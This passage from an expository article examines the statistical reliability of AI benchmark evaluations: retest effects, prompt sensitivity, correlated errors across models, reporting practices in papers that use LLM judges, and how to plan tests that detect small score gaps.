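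In the psychosis study, several brain responses were smaller at the second session, probably because the participants had got used to the task. Answering questions does not change a model's weights, the numerical settings from training on which its answers depend. If the evaluator starts a new conversation for each item, the model cannot tire, get used to the task or learn from the test.

Any retest interval for people is a compromise, because they may remember their answers after a day and may have changed after a year. Neither problem arises with a model that the evaluator has downloaded. If the software and settings stay the same, a rerun measures the same thing after two years as after two minutes.

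Models have a kind of short-term memory within a conversation because, as Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a model's earlier answers become part of the text it responds to. If a model begins a personality questionnaire by describing itself as outgoing, it may give outgoing answers to later questions because they fit the conversation so far. Its answers would then look consistent even if it gave the opposite answers in a new conversation. Asking each question in a separate conversation avoids this.

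Evaluators usually reach commercial models through a company's servers, and the company can change the system at any time. Lin argues that evidence of reliability applies only to the version tested. But scores may change little between versions. In one study that Lin cites, the personality scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed stable for about four months, across two versions.

The performance of a model served by a company may change over time even when its version stays the same. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. The 6,930 answers, each scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.632. Scores showed no overall drift but appeared to rise and fall in daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer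 averages. They suggest that companies may switch to methods that use less computation and are slightly less accurate when their servers are busy.

The published figures imply that the cycles had a standard deviation of about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Single answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, so the cycles accounted for only about 2% of their variance. Random variation in single answers averages out over a long benchmark, so cycles of this size would matter a great deal there if they affected all the questions at the same hours. The experiment used only one problem, so it can't show whether they would.

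The evidence for the cycles is also somewhat mixed. There was no peak at exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours, but they found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend, and found faster responses at the weekend but fairly stable performance. Five days are too few to rule out a cycle that shifts scores by a few points. Until there is better evidence, evaluators comparing models can guard against such cycles by spreading each model's runs over several days and testing all the models at the same hours.

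Unlike a person, a model cannot improve at a test by taking it, but its developer may have trained it on text that included the test questions. Suppose two models can each solve 70% of the problems in a subject, but one saw 40 of a benchmark's 200 questions during training and gets all 40 right. That model will score 76%, and its 6-point lead will appear in every rerun and, on average, in random halves of the questions.

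When people take a test twice, the effect of practice appears as a change between their first and second scores. If test questions leaked into a model's training data, they have already raised its first score, so there is no earlier score to compare it with. The evaluator needs questions the model cannot have seen, such as ones written after its training ended. Lin describes a similar problem with personality questionnaires that are widely available online. Models may answer them very consistently, but the consistency can disappear when the wording is less familiar.

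### Copies and direct estimates of error

Luck and colleagues had to imagine a participant who could repeat a session 10,000 times without learning or tiring. An evaluator with a large enough budget can actually run a benchmark that many times, because a model doesn't learn or tire between runs. The standard deviation of the model's scores across runs is then a direct estimate of its run-to-run error. The standard error of this estimate is about 24% with ten runs and about 10% with 50.

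Psychologists who have only two sessions from each person must pool data from many people to estimate the error between sessions, and the resulting average may not apply to any one person. An evaluator can estimate the error separately for each AI model, even when testing only one, in which case a reliability coefficient would be meaningless.

Copies also help with experiments on prompts. A person who has answered a question in one wording will remember it when asked it again in another. An evaluator can give the two wordings to the same model in separate conversations, and neither answer will affect the other. It is therefore practical to test every model on every item with every prompt, often several times.

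Anand used repeated samples to check for false alarms. For 12 of the systems, Anand collected two extra sets of answers with identical settings, so any difference between sets from the same system was due to chance. Under the most common evaluation procedure, 2.5% of these comparisons showed a significant difference, below the 5% that such a test allows. Brain researchers have no equivalent check, because a participant who returns for a second session may have changed.

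Rerunning a benchmark shows only the error from sources that the evaluator allows to vary, and a fixed seed or a cache can hide even that. Lin adds that the settings that produce the most repeatable answers may be the least representative of ordinary use.

Lin warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. The answers may show very precisely how that model behaves, but a claim about language models in general would rest on a sample of one, however many copies of the model were run.

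### A panel that is not a random sample

The psychosis researchers recruited people at high risk so that their results would apply to others at similar risk. A panel of AI models usually consists of whatever models developers have released and the evaluator can afford to test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that factor analysis, which looks for the abilities behind a set of scores, needs a sample from a population of respondents. For language models, even defining that population is hard.

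The models in a panel are often related too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. On another leaderboard, two closely related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so a panel of the best models may be less varied than its list of developers suggests.

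A standard formula from survey research shows how much information such overlap can remove:

effective number = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to nine LLM judges from seven model families. Together they were worth only about two independent judges. The formula gives that result if the average correlation between their errors is 0.44.

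A reliability coefficient depends on the variance of the models' true scores, which is hard to estimate from a small panel. The next table shows how uncertain the estimate would be even if the scores contained no measurement error and the panel were a random sample from a normal distribution.

| Number tested | Example | 95% range for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
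| 6 | Models in *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 0.39 to 6.0 |
| 14 | Models in the study of LLM judges | 0.53 to 2.6 |
| 42 | Systems in the study of LLM judges | 0.68 to 1.6 |
| 571 | At-risk group in the psychosis study | 0.89 to 1.13 |

Measurement error widens these ranges. Researchers estimate the real variance by subtracting the error components from the observed variance, so uncertainty in each of these quantities adds to the uncertainty of the result (Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*). Anand's estimate of the variance between systems was therefore uncertain by more than 100%, while the minimum detectable difference, which depends only on the error components, was uncertain by about 7%.

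*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) analysed a leaderboard with 4,576 models, enough to estimate the variance very precisely. But most of the differences were between small, weak models and large, capable ones. The scores had effectively 1.78 independent dimensions for the full set and 3.94 for the top 10%. High reliability on the full leaderboard would therefore mainly show that the benchmarks can separate small models from large ones. A customer choosing between the best models needs to know how they differ on the other dimensions.

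An evaluator can avoid the sampling problem by treating the panel as fixed, as Messing does. Shavelson and Webb describe the same approach for a school system that wants to assess only its own teachers. With a fixed panel, the variance between models describes only the models on the list, and most of the uncertainty in Anand's estimate disappears because it came from allowing for other systems that might have been tested.

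A fixed panel is a good choice for a leaderboard, but its reliability coefficient can't be generalized to next year's models. The minimum detectable difference is more likely to carry over, though it can change if new models vary more from item to item or prompt to prompt.

### Prompt sensitivity as error or as a trait

A tired participant may miss a sound on one trial and hear it on the next, whereas a model's reaction to a prompt can be much more systematic. Lin cites an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. If the labels have the same effect on every run, it is not obvious that an evaluator should call that effect error.

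Jo and Wilson express the problem by adding terms to the classical equation:

observed score on an item = capability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

One argument is that researchers can often treat the effects of wording and context on people as noise that averages to zero, but that these effects on AI systems are systematic. The difference is partly one of degree, since survey researchers have long known that wording changes people's answers. With only one wording per question, an evaluator cannot separate the model's capability from the effect of that wording.

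Suppose two models take a benchmark with four prompts, of which the first is the one its builders published.

| Prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (published) | 78 | 75 |
| 2 | 64 | 74 |
| 3 | 68 | 76 |
| 4 | 82 | 75 |
| Average | 73 | 75 |
| Best | 82 | 76 |

Model X leads Model Y by 3 points with the published prompt and by 6 when each model gets its best prompt, but Model Y leads by 2 when scores are averaged across prompts. The ranking therefore depends on which comparison the evaluator chooses, and that choice is unrelated to random variation between runs.

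Using one fixed prompt has the same advantages as any standardised test. Every model gets the same instructions, and anyone can easily repeat the comparison. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering tools, for which simplicity and a common standard matter more than a precise theory of capability. They reply that even a simple benchmark involves assumptions about which variation matters, and that evaluators should state them. Identical instructions also don't guarantee equal treatment, because the published prompt may resemble one model's training data more than another's.

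Fixing the prompt makes reliability look higher without improving the measurement. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives an invented example in which pupils write essays on three topics and two raters mark each essay. The generalizability coefficient is 0.74 if the topics are treated as a sample of many possible topics, and 0.88 if every future test will use the same three. Brennan adds that fixing every facet, such as topics or raters, would be nonsensical because the error would then be zero by definition. An evaluator who fixes the items, the prompt and the seed comes close to this.

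Averaging over prompts suits a claim about models that many people will use in their own words, but it requires deciding which prompts to include. Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording average to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, but accept that nobody knows the full range and that generated rewordings can only approximate it. Messing's conditions for prompt variants at least prevent an average from mixing different tests.

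Four prompts may be too few for a firm conclusion. In the example, Model Y's lead ranges from −7 to 10 points across the prompts, so its average lead of 2 points has a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate for other prompts. The average also doesn't show that Model X's scores vary by 18 points and Model Y's by only 2, which a customer might want to know.

Giving each model its best prompt makes sense for a company that will write one prompt for its product and improve it before launch, because performance with prompts it will never use is irrelevant to the company. Lin's distinction between performance and competence supports this choice in other cases too. A model may have an ability but fail to show it under particular test conditions, for example because a limit on output length cuts off the answer. If the evaluator wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, its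 best performance is more informative than its average.

A search for the best prompt can also exaggerate performance, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck, as with the 27 private variants of Llama 4. The evaluator can correct this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring the model on another. The search must be equally thorough for every model, or the ranking will partly reflect how much prompt searching was done for each.

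With this approach, as in Anand's study, the object of measurement is a system, meaning a model together with its prompt. Differences between prompt configurations of the same model mattered less on the other item sets than on MT-Bench. They accounted for 46.7% of the variance between systems on AlpacaEval 2, 26.1% on Arena-Hard, and none on the items Anand had chosen. When the object of measurement was the model alone, the single-judge ceiling on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 0.706 to 0.567. A benchmark can therefore rank systems more reliably than it ranks models.

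An evaluator could also treat prompt sensitivity as a score and check its reliability. This would involve calculating how much each model's benchmark score varies over one set of prompts, repeating the calculation with a second set, and correlating the results across models. Lopez and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for habituation in people. A high correlation would show that some models are consistently more sensitive than others, while a low one would mean that the apparent differences depended on which prompts the evaluator chose.

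### Reliability without people

These differences do not make reliability statistics invalid for AI, because the algebra does not require the objects of measurement to be people. Brennan notes that educational studies often compare whole classes and treat the pupils as one source of error. Shavelson and Webb describe a "principle of symmetry", proposed by Jean Cardinet and colleagues, under which any facet of a study can become its object of measurement. The researcher estimates the variance components in the same way whichever facet is chosen, then decides which components count as real differences and which as error.

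Testing more models makes estimates of item difficulty more reliable, just as adding items makes models' scores more reliable. Suppose the items in the invented benchmark differ in average difficulty with a variance of 500, and an evaluator wants to know which are hardest. The models are now a source of error, because some items suit some models better than others. On a single item, the model-by-item variance is 800 and the run variance is 200, for a total of 1,000. With ten models, the reliability of the items' difficulty is 500/(500 + 1,000/10), or 0.83. With 40 models, it is 0.95.

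Hardy and Kim used this flexibility in their study of teaching. They treated combinations of a lesson and a question about it as the objects of measurement, and the models and three prompt styles as sources of error.

The lack of random sampling is a harder objection, and psychologists argued about it long before language models existed. Shavelson and Webb quote Jane Loevinger, who objected in 1965 that test builders almost always choose items by expert judgment rather than at random from a population. Shavelson and Webb reply that a researcher can treat a facet as random if its conditions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them for others that might have been in the study would not change what the researcher expects to find.

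Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for the trials in a brain recording, as Rocha and colleagues argue, and often for benchmark items that the same people wrote by the same method. It is plausible for prompt variants that meet Messing's conditions, but much less plausible for models. Two updates of one model are more alike than models from different companies, and this year's models do not represent next year's well. An evaluator can partly address this by estimating the variance between model families separately from the variance within them, as Shavelson and Webb suggest for human populations with distinct subgroups. This requires several families with several models in each.

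Under the theory, the evaluator decides what the scores are supposed to represent. Brennan emphasises that investigators choose which conditions are acceptable, and that one investigator's choice may be of little interest to another. An evaluator can use the formulas to calculate a coefficient for a fixed prompt or a random one, but not to determine which is right for a particular customer.

Studies of evoked potentials also cannot define the object of measurement for AI models. A person remains the same person from one session to the next, even if they have changed in some real way. A model's name may refer to a set of weights, a model with a particular system prompt, or a commercial service that changes from month to month. Two evaluators who test "the same model" may therefore be measuring different things, and a disagreement between their scores counts as error only if they intended to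 measure the same thing.

A reliable score also does not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Lin argues that changing the respondent changes what a score could mean, so evidence that a questionnaire measures anxiety in people does not establish that it measures anxiety in a model. A model might agree on every run that it worries about the future because its training data contain many similar sentences. A reliability study would correctly show that the answer was stable, but researchers would need other evidence to establish what it measured.

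## What published evaluations report and what a ranking needs

Readers need to know how many items, prompts, judges and runs produced the scores before they can judge whether one model's lead is larger than the measurement error. Researchers often leave out some of these numbers.

### An audit of papers that use LLM judges

Alongside the experiment on LLM judges, Anand examined how researchers report results from them. Anand drew 320 papers at random from a list of 628 from 2024 to 2026, and 227 of the 320 compared AI systems using an LLM judge. A language model recorded what each paper disclosed, and a person checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers.

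Of those 30 papers, the person found five (16.7%) that reported whether the evaluation was run more than once, and the model found six (20.0%). The person's estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 34%, but the model found a similar share, 19.8%, across all 227 papers. The true share may be lower, because the count includes papers that repeated a comparison only to reverse the order of the answers.

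Anand estimates that 46% to 67% of papers report a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval or a significance test. More papers name the judge (91.2%) and give the number of items (70.0%).

The audit covers only papers with LLM judges, but reporting is also patchy for benchmarks that use answer keys or automated tests. Messing notes that SWE-bench scores come with no interval. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test agents on machine-learning research tasks, give a standard error that covers only variation between reruns. OpenAI calculates its intervals in a similar way and acknowledges that they can be too narrow.

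Statistical validation may be becoming less common in language-model evaluation papers. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arias and colleagues in which the share of papers with such validation fell from 32.6% to 28.0%.

### Published gains and detectable differences

Anand also collected the main improvement that each paper reported. Sixty of these gains were on rating scales that Anand could convert to a 0-to-5 scale. Their median was 0.28 points, and the middle half ran from 0.13 to 0.63. In Anand's own experiment, the minimum detectable difference with one judge and one run ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median published gain was smaller than the minimum detectable difference for every benchmark in that experiment.

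This comparison is rough because most of the 60 gains came from tests whose error Anand had not measured. A benchmark's own scoring instructions may also be more precise than the general ones Anand used, as they were for MT-Bench. Anand therefore treats the share of gains below the floor as an upper limit. That share was 60% to 73% using the floors of two public benchmarks.

The 17 gains on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17 points, and all were below the benchmark's floor of 0.54 for 80 items. That floor is for Anand's full panel of nine judges. If the real differences between systems are the same size for the panel of six current judges, Anand's variance components imply a floor of about 0.39 for that panel. For a claim about one particular judge's scores, the floor would be about 0.26. The median gain is below all three floors, but some of the 17 gains may be 0.26 or more.

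The floors also apply to two systems as different as any two in Anand's panel. Many researchers instead compare a model with a modified version of itself. Items and judges that favour one version will often favour the other too, so the error in the gap between their scores is probably smaller than the floors suggest.

A gain below the floor may still be real. The researchers would need more data to distinguish it from measurement error.

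Another 53 papers reported win rates from pairwise judging. Their median gain was 7.0 percentage points, and 37 of the 53 gains were below Anand's floor of about 10 points for benchmarks of the usual length. Using two judges lowers the floor, but 27 gains were still below it. The median gain was also smaller than the 8.6 points that a system gained in Anand's experiment when its answer was shown first.

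### Paired comparisons and clustered questions

Much of the current advice on uncertainty starts from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and using the differences:

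standard error of the gap = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of questions

As with relative error, this removes the difficulty that the models share.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Questions about one passage, or translations of one problem, are not, so Miller groups them into clusters. For each question, the evaluator calculates how far the difference between the models is from its average, then adds up these deviations within each cluster:

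clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster totals) ÷ number of questions

If one model does better on all of a passage's questions, the deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. The same method works for a single model's score. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for this clustering raised the standard error in Miller's data from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The benchmark was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

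Accounting for clustering can change a conclusion. In one of Miller's invented examples, two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. If an evaluator treats the 2,500 questions as independent and ignores the pairing, the gap of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 1.2 and looks significant. If the evaluator accounts for both pairing and clustering, the standard error is 1.7 and the gap is no longer significant.

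Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a benchmark needs. The main example assumes that each model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, that the two models' chances correlate at 0.5, and that the evaluator can read those chances directly from the model, which avoids the randomness of sampled answers. Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, but an arithmetic slip makes the variance of the differences 1/9 instead of 1/12. Correcting it lowers the requirement to 727. With a single sampled answer per question, the requirement rises to about 3,600.

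Miller's "minimum detectable effect" is the true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time, which makes it 43% larger than the minimum detectable difference for the same data.

Stanford AIMS Lab recommends scoring at temperature zero to remove a source of variation, but Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. For example, suppose a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At the normal temperature, averaging many answers can reduce the variance per question from 1/4 to 1/12. At zero, the model always answers a given question right or always answers it wrong, so the variance stays at 1/4 however often the evaluator repeats the question.

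Miller's formulas have no terms for prompts or judges. For the invented benchmark, they would give a minimum detectable difference of 6.2 points instead of 9.2. Miller also gives little evidence on how much of the error in real comparisons comes from the questions and how much from random variation in the answers.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much error came from random variation in models' answers and how much from the choice of questions, for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, variation in the answers usually contributed more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring about 50% typically need to differ by about 8 points for the gap to be significant if each model answers each question once. Averaging many answers per question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

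Wang also found a rule of thumb for one answer per question:

standard error of the gap ≈ √(p × (1 − p) ÷ number of questions)

Here p is one model's proportion of correct answers. Readers can use the formula to check published comparisons that lack error bars. For two models scoring about 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.0 points, so a gap of less than 4 points is not significant, even before accounting for the effect of prompts.

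### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes from NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. It is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes differences in difficulty between questions, which don't change when the same questions are used again.

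Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes. For example, a 3-point gap on the invented benchmark exceeds the 2.8 points that a rerun of the same questions would rarely produce, but not the corresponding 6.2 points for new questions under the same prompt.

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it depends on more assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulties had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels.

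The analysis separates variance between questions from variance within them, but does not separately estimate variance from the prompt or the judge. An evaluator who used it with a single prompt could get an accurate confidence interval for similar questions and still not know whether rewording the prompt would reverse the ranking. The evaluator must also decide which questions count as similar.

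### Rankings of more than two models

A ranking of six models contains 15 pairs, and testing each pair adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

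Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three missed the 0.0033 threshold in a second analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034.

The second analysis used a mixed model that allowed some subjects to be harder than others but assumed that a hard subject was equally hard for every model. It therefore left out the variation that arises when whole subjects suit some models better than others, which Miller's clustered paired errors would include.

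### Whether a cut-off can certify a ranking

Instead of testing pairs, an evaluator might require a reliability coefficient of at least 0.80, a convention like those that brain researchers use. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, the coefficient determines how many pairs of models the ranking puts in the wrong order:

share of pairs in the wrong order = arccos(√reliability) ÷ π

The angle is in radians. The table also shows how often two independent evaluations would disagree about a pair and how many pairs would differ by more than the minimum detectable difference.

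| Reliability | Pairs in the wrong order | Pairs that two evaluations order differently | Pairs that differ detectably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 14% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 10% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 5% | 84% |

At a reliability of 0.80, a ranking of ten models would have about seven of its 45 pairs in the wrong order. Most of the mistakes would involve models with similar scores, which are often the ones a customer is choosing between. The reliability coefficient describes the whole set of models, so it can't show which pairs to trust.

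A cut-off can also turn a trivial difference into a pass or a fail. When Anand used MT-Bench's own scoring method, the full data gave a single-judge ceiling of 0.804, so one judge could reach 0.80 with 860 items. When the data were restricted to match another analysis, the ceiling was 0.798, so one judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items.

The minimum detectable difference is more useful for comparing a particular pair of models, but it is a cut-off too, and gaps just above and just below it are almost equally strong evidence. The probability of ranking the pair in the wrong order changes gradually with the true gap between them. If that gap is known, the probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −gap ÷ (√2 × SEM). On the invented benchmark, with an SEM of 3.3 points, a model whose true score is 3 points higher has a 26% chance of ranking below the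 other.

A high chance of ranking two systems in the wrong order doesn't always matter. Anand estimates that this chance is 45% to 49% for neighbouring systems in the true top ten when there is one judge. Their true scores differ by only about 0.01 points on a scale of 0 to 5, so a customer who chose the worse one would lose almost nothing. An evaluator should first decide how large a gap would matter, then check whether the test can detect it.

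### Planning a test for a 3-point gap

Suppose a customer would switch models for an improvement of 3 points. The variances of the invented benchmark, set out in the earlier section on reliability statistics, show what a test would need:

error variance = 800 ÷ items + 6 ÷ prompts + 200 ÷ (items × prompts × runs per prompt)

The minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × √2 times the square root of this variance. The calculation leaves out higher-order interactions, such as a prompt that suits one model only on certain items. Every model answers every item with every prompt.

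| Items | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Answers per model | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Chance of a wrong order if the true gap is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 9.2 | 26% |
| 200 | 1 | 20 | 4,000 | 8.8 | 25% |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 6.0 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.3 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 20,000 | 2.9 | 2% |

Twenty reruns barely help because they reduce only the run variance, which was 1 of the original 11 squared points. Ten prompts take half as much compute and reduce the error far more. Most of the remaining error then comes from the choice of items, so the evaluator also needs a longer benchmark.

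The last design would still miss a true 3-point gap almost half the time, because the observed gap would fall below 2.9 points. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,000 items and 40 prompts.

The evaluator can collect far fewer answers by giving each item only one prompt. With 1,000 items and 20 prompts, each prompt would cover 50 items, in the same arrangement for every model. This would cut the answers per model from 20,000 to 1,000 and raise the minimum detectable difference only from 2.9 to 3.2 points. Spreading the original 200 answers over ten prompts would lower that difference from 9.2 to 6.6 points. Higher interactions would make these smaller designs somewhat less precise.

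Reruns may help more on real benchmarks than on the invented one, where model-by-item variance is four times run variance. Wang usually found that chance variation in the answers was the larger source of variance. If the invented benchmark's variances were swapped, to 200 for model-by-item and 800 for runs, twenty reruns would lower the detectable gap from 9.2 to 7.4 points. Ten prompts would lower it to 3.9, because each new prompt also produces a new set of answers.

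Varying the conditions also worked better than repeating them in experiments on real benchmarks. On MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget first for new questions and then for new prompts. For LLM judges, Anand calculated that a single run was best at every budget examined. With 120 judgments per system on MT-Bench, the best design was 30 items with four judges.

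An evaluator has to estimate the variances first, and Messing recommends doing so with a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in practice. Such estimates may be poor. A pilot with five models and four prompts could give a model-by-prompt variance of 6 when the true value is anywhere from about 3 to 16, even if the scores contain no other noise. If the true value is 16, the design with 1,000 items and 20 prompts would detect only gaps of at least 3.5 points.

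For a customer who will always use the published prompt, a single run of 1,000 items would have a minimum detectable difference of 2.8 points.

### What to report

Reporting standards are not yet settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early-2026 request for comments on a draft guide, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

A report should first state whether its claim covers only the questions tested or others like them, and whether it is limited to one prompt and one judge. It should then give the number of items, clusters, prompts, judges and runs, along with the model version, the temperature and any caching. If it includes a reliability coefficient, it should also name the judges and the panel of models.

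The report should give the paired gap and its interval for each important pair of models. Miller also suggests publishing the correlation between the two models' question scores, which lets readers calculate the paired standard error from the models' separate standard errors. Publishing the score for every question would let readers compare any pair and check for clusters. An evaluator who compared many pairs should state how many and whether the intervals account for that number.

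For the test with 1,000 items and 20 prompts, an evaluator could report the main result as follows: "Model X scored 3.0 points higher than Model Y (95% interval 0.1 to 5.9). The interval allows for other questions written in the same way and other prompts that meet our published rules. We planned this comparison before seeing the scores." If the evaluator had instead picked the pair from a ranking of six models, a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons would widen the interval to between −1.4 and 7.4 points.
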